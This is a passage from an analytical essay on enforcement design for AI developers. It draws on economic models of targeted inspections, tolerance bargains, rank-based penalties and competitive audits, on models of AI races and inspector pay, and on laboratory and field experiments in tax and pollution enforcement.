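To get more compliance, the regulator has to keep firms in the strict group longer and give them less time in the light group, which makes the light group less of a reward and limits what targeting can achieve. With the numbers used here, no version of Friesen's rule can keep a firm compliant more than about 65% of the time. Harrington's rule can reach higher rates, but it then loses most of its advantage over random audits. It needs at least about seven inspections every ten periods to get 90% compliance, while random audits would get full compliance with a little over eight.

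### Firms with different and hidden costs

Harrington's result assumes identical firms whose costs the regulator knows. Raymond (1999), in a reply that reuses the title *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs.

To see why, suppose the regulator in the example lowers the chance of inspection in the strict group from 0.5 to 0.3. Firms now wait longer for the inspection that would release them, so they spend a quarter of their time in the strict group instead of a sixth. The regulator gets more compliance from fewer inspections. But the rule now works only on firms whose compliance costs are below about 10.7, so a firm with a cost of 11 would stop complying altogether.

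Any rule designed to use as few inspections as possible has this fragility. Cason and Gangadharan point out that when Harrington's model is set to minimize inspections, a firm in the strict group only just prefers to comply. In their laboratory experiment, participants also switched between complying and violating less sharply than the model predicts. A regulator that has to guess its firms' costs would have to inspect more than the minimum to leave a margin for error.

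A second problem is that a laggard can take up a large share of inspections. With the chance of inspection back at 0.5, a firm in the strict group complies only if its cost is below about 25.7. Suppose D's cost is 30, while A, B and C still have costs of 10. D never complies, so once it enters the strict group it never leaves. On average, inspectors then visit D every second period, while A, B and C each need one visit every six periods, so D takes up as many inspections as the other three combined.

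A regulator that had planned for four firms like A would need 50% more inspections than it expected. If it can't add them, it has to inspect some firms less often. It will be tempted to choose the firms in the light group because they have better records, and those firms will then have even less reason to fear being moved to the strict group. Under a record rule, D can therefore still protect the other firms by taking up inspectors' time, even though ranking below them doesn't protect them.

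Hidden costs matter less if one violation is informative about a company's other activities. In a study of Texas that Vreugdenhil co-authored, accepted for publication in 2025, a violation at one plant lets inspectors step up enforcement at the owner's other plants. When the costs of an owner's plants are related, inspectors can find the bad actors without visiting every plant. The study finds that this works substantially better than treating each plant separately or not targeting at all. The equivalent for AI would be to inspect all of a developer's models more closely after a violation with one of them, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with being careful only with its flagship.

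### Tolerance as a bargain

Heyes's survey summarises another explanation, from Heyes and Rickman, for why regulators ignore so many violations. A regulator usually enforces several rules against the same firm, so it can ignore violations of one rule in exchange for compliance with another.

Suppose a developer has to secure its model weights and report incidents promptly. Complying with each rule costs 15, and the largest fine for breaking either is 10. If the regulator punishes every violation, the developer breaks both rules and pays 20. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation as long as the developer complies with the other rule, the developer accepts, because 15 is less than 20. The developer now follows one rule instead of neither, so the regulator gets more compliance than a strict one would, even though it collects no fines and looks lax.

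The same offer reduces compliance when the duties are cheap to meet. If each costs 8, a strict regulator gets the developer to comply with both, while the bargain lets the developer drop one. The regulator doesn't know the costs, so it can't tell which developers to bargain with.

The size of the fine determines whether the policy helps overall. Suppose compliance costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the regulator offers every firm the bargain. At a maximum fine of 0.25, the bargain raises compliance from 25% to 37.5%. At 0.5 it makes no difference, and at 0.75 it cuts compliance from 75% to 50%. On this reasoning, tolerance makes more sense for California, with its small fines, than for the European Commission.

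The bargain doesn't depend on how a developer compares with its rivals, but it does let a developer settle for half-compliance. This narrows the room to fall short where fines are weak, because the developer would otherwise not comply at all, but widens it where fines are strong.

The arrangement can also fail if someone other than the regulator can enforce the rules. Suppose a private group can sue over the violation that the regulator has agreed to overlook, and each violation can bring only one penalty of 10. Keeping the bargain now costs the developer 15 + 10 = 25, while breaking both rules costs 20, so it goes back to breaking both. Heyes expects private lawsuits to weaken Harrington's scheme too, because the scheme relies on known violations going unpunished. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave other laws in force, so an AI regulator couldn't promise a developer that nobody else would sue.

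A regulator might also promise lighter treatment to firms that report their own violations. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) adds this to Harrington's model and separates accidental violations from deliberate ones. In this model, firms look harder for accidental violations, report more of them and repair more of the damage. But under reasonable conditions, self-reporting can replace deliberate compliance. A developer that can earn lenient treatment by reporting accidents has less need to earn it by obeying expensive rules.

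### Filling the strict group by rank

In Harrington's model, the size of the strict group depends on how many firms inspectors catch. A regulator with a fixed staff can't work that way, because in a year when inspectors catch many firms, the group would become too large for the staff to inspect. Liu (2008), in *Essays on Environmental Policies Under Incomplete Enforcement*, solves this problem by fixing the size of both groups and making firms compete for places.

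Liu's main simulation has 100 firms and ten inspections per period. The best arrangement in it is to put seven firms in the strict group and inspect all of them, then inspect three more chosen at random from the 93 in the light group. Inspectors fine any firm whose emissions exceed the legal standard, then rank the ten inspected firms by emissions. The seven dirtiest go into the strict group for the next period, and the three cleanest go into the light group.

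Meeting the standard no longer guarantees that a firm leaves the strict group, because a compliant firm stays there if too many others are cleaner. This competition gives these firms a reason to do better than the law requires, and in some of the simulations they do.

The other 93 firms each have only about a 3% chance of inspection per period and make very little effort. In a simulation with 25 firms and seven inspections, a firm in the strict group makes about 60 times as much effort as a firm in the light group. Random inspection still produces the least effort overall. *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity* (Liu and Neilson, 2013) recommends giving about two-thirds of inspections to the strict group and finds that even a poor split can beat random inspection. Ranking therefore leaves firms in the strict group less room to make little effort, while firms in the light group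 have about as much room as before.

The firms in Liu's model are identical, so any of them might end up in the strict group. *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu, 2015) models firms that differ in the size of their regulated activity and compete to avoid future audits. In the paper's laboratory tests, people responded to the competition much as the theory predicts.

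But a laggard won't compete. If the strict group has one place and inspectors check all four developers, D takes the place every year, and A, B and C can again settle just above D. Ranking therefore brings back the protection that a record rule was supposed to remove. Under Harrington's original rule, any of those three would have moved to the strict group if an inspector had found it in violation.

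The regulator could also ignore firms' past records and still make them compete to avoid audits. In *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms*, Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee (2011) argue that comparing firms within the same period has some advantages over basing audits on past compliance. One is that a firm can't use last year's clean inspection as cover for violating this year. And as long as every firm has some chance of being audited, one poor performer can't fully protect the others from audits.

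## What models of AI regulation say about whom to penalise

Economists developed most of the theory so far for workplaces, tax offices and polluting factories. Researchers have since modelled AI developers directly, but three of the main models, from 2020, 2023 and 2025, contain no penalty for the worst firm. They deal with where the law should place a duty, what a penalty should take away and how to pay inspectors, all of which affect how safe a developer chooses to be.

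### A duty on the wrong company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build one product. A general-purpose developer makes an AI model with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a use such as medical screening and can make it safer. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both, and enforces it perfectly.

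In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level ends up at 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does. The developer considers doing no safety work at all:

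1. Before the rule, this would have cut the product's safety to 0.25, because the specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives.
2. Under the rule, the specialist has to make up the difference. Going from 0 to 0.49 costs it 0.240 and its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business.
3. The developer therefore loses only 0.005 in revenue and saves the 0.0625 it used to spend on safety.

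The developer stops its safety work, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum lowers safety in this way for every fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share. If the companies instead bargain over the split after the regulator announces the 0.49 rule, the deal with the highest joint profit gives the developer about 88% of the revenue and leaves the specialist with no profit.

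Stronger requirements on both companies can increase both companies' profits. If each added 0.5 to the product's safety, it would reach 1 and each company would earn 0.25. They can't achieve this by agreement, because once the developer has added its 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding only 0.25. A minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product would prevent the specialist from doing that. A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone would also produce a safe product, but the developer would do only enough to keep the specialist in business and would take all the profit.

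The developer in this model does less about safety because another company has to comply. This differs from sheltering behind a laggard, which depends on another company failing to comply. The two companies in the model are also partners, not rivals, and neither breaks the law. The model therefore supports placing duties on general-purpose developers, as California, New York and the EU do, but it can't help a regulator choose among violators. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which also assumes perfect enforcement, covers a similar supply chain and finds that competition among the downstream firms generally raises investment in safety.

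### Slowing down unsafe developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. Each developer can take safety precautions or skip them to save money and move faster. If the winner skipped precautions, a disaster may wipe out everything it gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

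In one of their examples, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 10,000 in a race that takes safe developers 100 rounds. Two safe developers each earn an average of 50 a round from the prize. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and earn 75 each if they avoid disaster. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and earns 150, again if it avoids disaster. The outcome then depends on how likely a disaster is:

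- Below about 33%, developers as a group earn more by being unsafe, because 75 minus a third is still 50.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more by being safe, but unsafe work spreads because it wins races.
- Above 78%, safe work spreads without any help.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish a rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Punishment, for example reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, slows both developers. If it stops the unsafe rival completely, safe development prevails throughout the middle range, even when punishing also stops the punisher. If it removes only three-quarters of the rival's speed and still stops the punisher, it succeeds only where the risk is above about 56%.

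In the model, punishment slows innovation too much when the risk is below 33%. If punishing takes little from the punisher and strongly affects its target, safe developers overtake unsafe ones even at this low risk, and the industry works slowly on technology that didn't need such caution. Rewards avoid this problem. They let a safe developer help another safe developer speed up, which doesn't discourage fast work where the risk is low. But rewards usually do less in the middle range of risk, partly because a developer that accepts help and gives none earns more than one that gives it. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows the risk and punishment when it is clearly high.

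The 33% boundary counts only the developers' own losses. If outsiders also lost as much as the developers did in a disaster, safe work would be better overall whenever the risk of disaster was above about 17%. The warning about too much punishment is therefore weaker for catastrophic risks.

This is a fixed-standard rule with competitors as the enforcers. An unsafe developer faces punishment no matter how unsafe its competitor is, and a race between two developers has no middle position. The model is therefore more informative about the kind of penalty than about whom to penalise. Han and colleagues report that their results hold if an unsafe developer also risks losing its income for the round, because the prize is so large that only speed matters. A real developer might similarly care more about an order that delayed its model than about a fine.

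A delay puts a developer behind, which could make it more likely to choose unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a similar race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. A regulator that delays a developer should therefore probably keep inspecting that developer afterwards.

### Paying inspectors for each offender they catch

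*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds government-licensed private inspectors to this race, and every developer has to hire one. An inspector can work carefully, which costs 1 more and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, or cheaply, which catches nobody. Developers see which kind of inspector they have before they decide how to behave. Any developer caught has to slow down.

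The government can't tell careful inspectors from cheap ones, so paying them all a flat amount would not make them more careful. Bova and colleagues compare two alternatives. Under a bounty, the government pays an inspector only for catching unsafe behaviour. Under "vigilant" pay, it pays every inspector but takes the money back from one that misses an offender. If the payment is 2 in both schemes, an inspector's profits are:

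| How developers behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, cheap | Vigilant pay, careful | Vigilant pay, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful inspector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With a bounty, careful inspection pays only while developers keep offending (the top row). Once developers learn to behave under careful inspectors, those inspectors catch nobody and lose the full cost of their work. Inspectors then switch to cheap methods, and developers go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because an inspector that catches nobody collects nothing. The paper's simulations use a payment of 1.2, and a bounty of that size wouldn't cover the cost of careful work even if every developer offended. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty tempts inspectors to exaggerate or invent violations.

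Vigilant pay rewards careful inspection in the middle row, where the inspector is paid for deterring developers. It works less well in the other two rows. When developers always offend, even a careful inspector misses too many of them to keep its pay, so it gives up. When developers are always safe, a cheap inspector earns more than a careful one, and inspectors grow complacent until a developer takes advantage. This is why some inspectors stay cheap and some developers stay unsafe in the simulations.

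Vigilant pay also requires the government to discover what the private inspectors missed, and this independent monitoring takes staff. Bova and colleagues find that a government doing all the inspections itself would deter unsafe work throughout the middle range, but would also slow more low-risk work. However, they assume that it would catch as many offenders as the private inspectors do, and an office with a few dozen people might not.

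This model doesn't rank developers, and a caught developer faces the same penalty whether it is the worst or merely bad. The bounty result could still matter to a public regulator. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it rates inspectors highly for the violations they report. An enforcement office that depends on winning penalties for its budget or prestige would have much the same incentive, and a laggard that offends every year would be a convenient source of cases. New York's new office partly avoids this because large developers share its running costs whether or not it finds violations. In the model, though, this kind of flat funding also gives inspectors no reason to be careful.

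### Rewarding the safer of two developers

A more recent model does compare developers with one another, but it uses a reward rather than a penalty. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, begin with a regulator that tests every AI model and bars those below a fixed level of safety. They prove that under this fixed standard, each developer either spends exactly what meeting the minimum costs or stays out of the market.

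They then add a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The regulator pairs the models that pass at random and gives the bonus to the safer one in each pair. Developers value the bonus differently, and each knows only its own valuation. A developer that values it at v spends

b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where p is the cost of meeting the minimum and F(v) is the share of developers that value the bonus at v or less. The last two terms are the extra spending, and they are positive for any developer with some chance of winning.

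Suppose the minimum costs 10, every developer finds it worth meeting, and their valuations of the bonus are spread evenly between 0 and 4. A developer that values the bonus at v then spends v²/8 more than the minimum. One that values it at 4 spends 12, one that values it at 2 spends 10.5, and one that values it at 0 spends 10. Average spending rises to about 10.7, but the least safe developer stays at the minimum. A regulator that worries most about the least safe developer would still have to raise the minimum.

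Random pairing limits how much one weak developer can protect the others. If D is the weak one among four developers, A is paired with D only a third of the time and otherwise has to beat B or C. In principle, a fine on the less safe model in each pair would create the same gap between winning and losing. But Bornstein and colleagues don't model such a fine, and it would give some developers a reason to stay out.

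In the model's calculations, the bonus raises spending on safety by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15%, compared with a minimum alone. These figures use assumed valuations because the model has no data on what real developers would pay for a bonus. The model also assumes that a regulator can reduce safety to one reliable score. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) allows for the uncertainty of testing a model on limited samples, but it includes only one provider, so it cannot rank providers against each other.

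### Restraining one developer or all of them

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three developers that share the danger of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race at full speed. A common limit, set to maximise their joint profit, cuts this to 6% and lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69.

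Restraint by one developer achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. When the restraint is slight, they may not slow down at all, and they speed up if the prize is small compared with their other potential gains. Gan's model has identical developers and no fines, so it doesn't test a penalty for the worst firm. But it suggests that an order slowing one developer might do little to slow the others.

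Safety requirements without a speed limit also reduce risk less than one might expect. If every developer must raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%, because developers race harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. Gan applies this to the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

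The simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closer to the choice that a short-staffed regulator faces. Each month, its regulator can do nothing, ask for voluntary commitments, order an audit, or fine a named company. In one version it must wait ten months between fines, so it can't pursue every company. But thresholds for the incident rate guide its decisions, and it is instructed to name a company only when its concern is specific to that company. Its instructions don't include targeting the lowest-ranked company, though a researcher could add this and see whether the other companies let their standards fall.

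## Laboratory experiments on penalising or auditing the worst

Nobody has tested penalising or auditing the worst performers on AI companies, but economists have run similar experiments with people, mostly university students. In some, whoever contributes least to a common fund pays a penalty. In others, participants report their own output or income, and inspectors are more likely to check whoever looks worst. Most people behaved better under either kind of rule than without it. But none of the experiments included a laggard, whose presence in theory lets everyone else stop just above the bottom.

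### Penalising the lowest contributor

The idea goes back to Yamagishi, who in 1986 let players pay into a fund used to punish whoever had contributed least. Contributions rose, but the players ended up better off at only some of the punishment costs Yamagishi tested.

Andreoni and Gee (2011) tested their own penalty on 144 participants in *Gun For Hire*. A computer sorted people into new groups of four every round and gave each person 5 tokens. A token was worth $3 to a player who kept it, while a token in the common fund paid $2 to each of the four members. Each member would therefore earn $15 from the tokens if all four kept everything, and $40 if all four contributed everything. The experimenters paid each person for one round drawn at random, and average earnings were $28.

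Without penalties, average contributions fell from 46% of the tokens to 26% over ten rounds. Some participants then played ten more rounds in which each group could buy the hired-gun penalty for $2 before contributing. Groups bought it 85% of the time and usually paid more than they had to. People contributed an average of 4.74 of their 5 tokens when the penalty was in force, and 0.71 when their group failed to raise the $2.

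Andreoni and Gee also ran sessions in which they imposed the penalty on everyone, and earnings there were not significantly different. This suggests that the result was not simply due to more cooperative groups buying the penalty.

They report that the penalty raised welfare by 15% to 40% compared with groups whose members could punish one another directly, by paying $1 to take $3 from someone else. The 15% gain was among participants who had started without any penalties. Contributions under the two systems were almost equal (4.16 tokens with the option to buy the penalty, 4.11 with direct punishment), but direct punishment cost each person $5.86 a round, compared with $1.35 for the hired gun. The 40% gain was among participants who had been able to punish one another from the start. Those who also gained the option to buy the penalty used it 72% of the time, and they contributed more and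 punished less.

Most of the 15% therefore came from ending feuds, which matters little to a regulator. The contribution of 4.74 tokens matters more, because contributions would have stayed low if players had aimed only to be second worst.

### Which part of the penalty matters

With 5 tokens there are only six possible contributions, so players might reach the highest without much reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore gave most of their participants 20 tokens. They recruited 332 students in Singapore, who earned about US$11 each, and ran ten rounds without a penalty followed by ten with one. Contributions averaged between 24% and 36% before the penalty. They varied the extra charge u for being lowest alone and the tie penalty t separately.

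| Tokens | Extra charge (u) | Tie penalty (t) | Average contribution | Rounds in which all four gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 53% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 94% | 40% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 91% | 37% |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 81% | 13% |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 21% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 72% | 4% |

Contributions stayed above 90% whenever both parts were present. They jumped as soon as the penalty began, and in the 20-token versions the second-lowest contributor tended to give more in the next round. In a race to the middle, that person would feel safe and keep giving the same amount.

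When the experimenters removed the extra charge, contributions fell by about 1.6 percentage points a round, after controlling for what had happened to each player in the previous round. This was surprising because, in theory, full contribution should still have been the only equilibrium with either size of tie penalty.

Without the extra charge, the penalty removes exactly the lowest contributor's gain over the next lowest, so the two earn the same. The lowest contributor would still do best to give slightly more than the others, but only a narrow range of increases would raise their earnings. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who miss this range learn to give less, and their simulations of such learning produced the same decline. This suggests that a fine should exceed what the worst firm saved by being unsafe. It is unclear by how much, because the smallest nonzero extra charge they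 tried was 0.5.

The tie penalty mattered less than one might expect, since groups without it tied below full contribution in only about 1% of rounds. I would be wary of relying on this result for AI regulation.

The computer reshuffled the four-person groups every round, so members had no time to settle on a shared level. But frontier developers face the same rivals year after year.

These experiments compared a rank rule with no rule. In *Sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), Kamijo, Nihonsugi and colleagues compared a rank rule with a fixed-standard rule. Both rules required a minimum contribution, but the fixed-standard rule punished everyone who fell short, while the rank rule punished only the worst violator. Theory predicts that, for the same requirement and penalty, punishing only the worst violator produces contributions at least as high as punishing everyone who falls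 short, and the results matched this prediction.

Rivalry helps when the fine is too weak to make compliance worthwhile, as in the four-developer example. The experiment is the most direct laboratory evidence against the worry about targeting the worst, though everyone in the groups it studied could improve.

### Auditing whoever looks worst

A regulator usually has to investigate before it can penalise anyone. The second group of experiments tests competitive audits, in which anyone caught in a violation is penalised, whatever their rank.

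In a 2011 experiment, Gilpatric and colleagues found that people reported more honestly under competitive audits than under random ones. Participants in that experiment chose only what to report. *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) built on it by also letting participants choose how much harm to cause.

They had 120 undergraduates play firms in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. Each firm chose an output from 0 to 40, which earned it money but imposed a cost on the whole group, as pollution does. It then reported its output and paid 0.70 for each unit reported. Inspectors checked two of the five firms every round. A firm caught hiding g units paid a fine of g²/40, plus the charge it had avoided. Participants earned about $20 on average.

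Under random audits, every firm had a 40% chance of inspection. Under competitive audits, a computer estimated each firm's output to within 17 units, and inspectors checked the two firms with the largest gaps between estimate and report.

Reporting one more unit costs a firm 0.70. Under random audits, the benefit is a smaller expected fine, so the firm hides output until the two are equal:

0.4 × (g/20 + 0.7) = 0.7

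This gives a gap of 21 units. Under competitive audits, reporting another unit also cuts the chance of inspection by 1/34, or about 3 percentage points. That saves the firm a further 1/34 of everything it would pay if caught:

0.4 × (g/20 + 0.7) + (g²/40 + 0.7g)/34 = 0.7

The gap falls to 8.9 units, with no more inspections than before.

In the experiment, people hid about 15 units under random audits and about 4 under competitive ones. Output was also lower under competitive audits, about 28 units compared with 31, although the theoretical prediction was 30 for both. As a result, groups achieved 77% of their highest possible joint benefit under competitive audits, compared with 61% under random ones.

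Competition made violations smaller but not much rarer. Between 70% and 80% of reports under competitive audits were still too low, which was not significantly different from the share under random audits, and nobody was honest in all 25 rounds. This is a kind of race to the middle, though one that ended close to full compliance. That would be good enough for pollution, where hiding 4 units does less harm than hiding 15, but it might not be for a safety measure that works only when a developer carries it out completely.

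Inspectors also found fewer hidden units under competitive audits, 5.7 per inspected firm compared with 15.0. An agency that judged itself by the violations it found would wrongly conclude that competitive audits were the worse method.

Half of the groups also saw photographs of their members, along with the true output and fines of those whom inspectors had checked. This made no significant difference to output or reporting. When asked about their reports, 30% of participants rated fear of detection and fines as extremely important, and only 7% said the same of how they looked to the group. These results give little support to embarrassing the worst developer instead of fining it, although a company may also lose customers, a risk the student participants did not face.

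### When rivals can see one another

Frontier developers know a lot about their rivals, which could help them exploit a rank rule. *Competitive vs. Random Audit Mechanisms in Environmental Regulation* (Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà, 2021) tested whether such knowledge undermines competitive audits. The 131 participants, mainly students in France, played seven rounds online in groups of three, with new partners each round, and earned about €25 each.

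Each person chose an activity level from 0 to 100 and then reported it, paying 2.5 for every reported unit. In every round, one member of each group of three was audited, with a penalty of 3 for every unreported unit. Under competitive audits, reporting less than the other two raised a person's chance of being audited. Some participants could see the activity levels the others had actually chosen before making their own reports.

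When participants could not see one another's activity, competitive audits improved reporting but not conduct. Average reports rose from 25 units to 68, while actual activity stayed at almost 90. When participants could see one another's activity, it was 84 under competitive audits and 90 under random ones. The best level for society was 75, so competitive audits closed about two-fifths of the gap between that level and activity under random audits.

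Visibility helps because it gives each participant a reason to limit its activity. If one participant increases its activity, the others expect it to report more, so they raise their own reports to avoid looking worse. This increases the first participant's chance of an audit.

However, under competitive audits, people hid more when they could see one another's activity, about 28 units compared with about 20 when they could not. A regulator would have gotten better conduct but less complete reports.

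Random audits are also a weak baseline, because they don't target anyone. In their 2015 experiments, Gilpatric and colleagues added a stronger one. They compared a rule under which participants competed to stay off the list for future audits with a fixed standard that decided who went on the list, whatever the others did. They concluded that competition may have important advantages, and that their competitive rule also achieved more compliance than simple random audits.

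### When reports are all the regulator has

Comparing reports is fair only if people have similar things to report or the regulator can tell how they differ. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when neither condition holds.

Their 200 participants, mostly students in the Czech city of Brno, earned about €9 each. Every round, a participant received a random income between 0 and 200 crowns and decided how much of it to declare. The tax was 60% of declared income, and anyone who faced an audit lost whatever they had hidden. The average chance of an audit was 40% in all three versions of the experiment:

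- In the random version, everyone had the same chance.
- In the reports-only version, people who declared less than the other four members of their group had a higher chance.
- In the version with a signal, people who *hid* more than the others had a higher chance. This represents a tax office with independent but imperfect information about each person's income.

In the reports-only version, the chance of an audit was

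0.4 − 0.004 × (own declared income − average declared by the other four)

If the other four declare 80 crowns on average, someone who honestly declares an income of 40 crowns has a 56% chance of an audit under this rule, while someone with an income of 200 crowns who declares only 100 has a 32% chance.

| | Random | Reports only | With a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average declared income | 52.9 | 63.5 | 70.9 |
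| Expected revenue per person | 50.9 | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Inequality after tax and fines (0 means equal incomes) | 0.363 | 0.347 | 0.293 |

Fišar and colleagues warn that the lack of a signal in the reports-only version can reduce compliance and worsen inequality, compared with the version that had one. Reports-only competition still raised declared income by a fifth compared with random audits. But it did not significantly change revenue or inequality, because auditors spent more time on poorer people, who had less to hide.

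An AI regulator that ranked developers by how many incidents they report could make the same mistake. A small developer with few users may have little to report, and would look secretive beside a large one that discloses half of its many incidents. Independent tests of the models, or access to developers' records, could indicate how much each developer has to report. The experiment suggests that this information is worth obtaining, but also that a competitive audit can improve reporting without it.

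### Cheating with a clean record

Participants in Brno declared about 5 crowns less in the round after an audit, perhaps because they thought another was unlikely soon. Fišar and colleagues note that field studies usually find the opposite. Under a record rule, inspectors return more often to anyone they catch, which should discourage this reaction.

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's version of that rule on 114 undergraduates, who each made 61 decisions and earned about $13. Participants in the light group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, compared with 50% and 300 in the strict group. The experimenters varied the cost of complying and the chance that a compliant participant would leave the strict group after an inspection.

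People with clean records cheated, as the model predicts. When complying cost 100 or more, participants in the light group violated between 73% and 93% of the time. The strict group was less predictable:

| Cost of complying | Violations with a 90% chance of release | Violations with a 10% chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% (predicted 0%) | 22% (predicted 0%) |
| 200 | 37% (predicted 0%) | 49% (predicted 100%) |
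| 375 | 64% (predicted 100%) | 81% (predicted 100%) |

The middle row shows enforcement leverage. The expected fine was 150, less than the 200 it cost to comply, yet participants with a good chance of release complied 63% of the time. Even those with a poor chance of release complied about half the time, although the model predicts that they would give up on complying.

Cason and Gangadharan explain these gradual changes by assuming that people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes cost more.

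They also describe an experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller that compared Harrington's rule with Friesen's proposal to move firms into the strict group at random. Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. The experiment found the same contrast between the groups, with people complying 12% of the time in the light group and 75% in the strict one.

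### Nobody refused to move

Students playing for $10 or $30 may not behave like companies with billions at stake, and it is hard to say in which direction this biases the results. A company can hire people to work out its best strategy, so it may follow the theory more closely than students do. Companies would then comply more than students where theory predicts full compliance, and less where it predicts that firms will rely on a worse firm to draw enforcement.

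Participants were also much more alike than AI developers are. In the common-fund experiments, everyone had the same number of tokens and the same returns. Song, in *Three Essays on Strategic Misreporting*, gave participants different costs of reporting, and competitive audits reduced misreporting by about as much as among identical participants. This is encouraging, but even the participants with high costs were still able to respond to the competition.

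A more serious limitation is that these experiments had no laggard. Every player in the common-fund experiments could afford to contribute everything. Cason and Gangadharan looked for participants who violated constantly, but everyone complied at least 15% of the time. An experimenter could add a laggard by having a computer play the fourth member and never contribute, but none of these experiments did so.

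The low earners in Brno are the closest substitute for a real laggard. They could not declare more than they had, so they were often at the bottom in the reports-only version, and richer participants could guess that someone else would look worse. According to the regression results, a person with an income of 180 crowns declared about 111 in that version and about 141 when the regulator had a signal, but only about 99 under random audits. Having poorer people below them let high earners hide more, but they were still under pressure to declare, because doing so reduced their chance of being caught in a competitive audit. The protection was also temporary, since everyone drew a new income each round, whereas a real laggard could stay at the bottom for years.

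## Field trials of inspection and collection rules

Regulators always have to deal with some laggards, such as people who can't pay their taxes whatever the city threatens and factory owners who would rather risk closure than run a filter. Randomised trials with a tax office in Peru, a pollution board in India and the American workplace safety agency therefore include laggards, who were missing from the laboratory experiments. None of these agencies used a pure rank rule, but each had to decide how much attention to give the worst cases.

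### How the same staff can get full payment or none

Suppose 100 taxpayers each owe a city $100. The city can seize money from only ten bank accounts, and it picks them at random from whoever hasn't paid. Anyone who settles early pays $50.

If everyone else settles, a lone holdout is certain to lose $100, so settling is cheaper. If nobody settles, each taxpayer has a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, an expected cost of $10, so waiting is cheaper. The tipping point is 20 holdouts, when the chance of seizure is one in two and waiting costs the same on average as settling. With the same staff and rules, the city could end up with nearly everyone paying or almost no one.

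*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) shows that a priority list leaves only the outcome in which everyone settles. The city, which can make ten seizures, numbers the taxpayers from 1 to 100 and announces that it will collect from non-payers in that order. Numbers 1 to 10 are certain to lose $100 if they wait, so they settle. Numbers 11 to 20 can work out that the city will then have all ten seizures left for them, so they settle too, and so on through number 100. The four developers were stuck at level 5 because the regulator drew lots among them instead of announcing an order.

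However, the last ten taxpayers have to reason ten steps ahead, and people in laboratory experiments rarely manage more than two or three. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon had already studied how well the idea works when people reason imperfectly and the city doesn't know who can pay, in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2020).

The proposed solution is to send threats in small batches. The city threatens only as many people as it could collect from, and gives them a deadline. These people don't have to consider what anyone else will do, because the city can carry out every threat. Once they pay, the city still has its seizures available and can threaten the next batch.

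### Putting the laggards last

A taxpayer who can't pay uses up a seizure, so the order of the list matters. Kapon and colleagues rank people by

(chance of paying × debt) ÷ (chance of not paying × cost of seizure)

With a seizure cost of 1, someone who owes $1,000 and is 90% likely to pay scores 9,000, while someone who owes $5,000 and is 10% likely to pay scores about 556. The city first threatens the person who owes less and is more likely to pay, which is almost the reverse of going after the worst offender.

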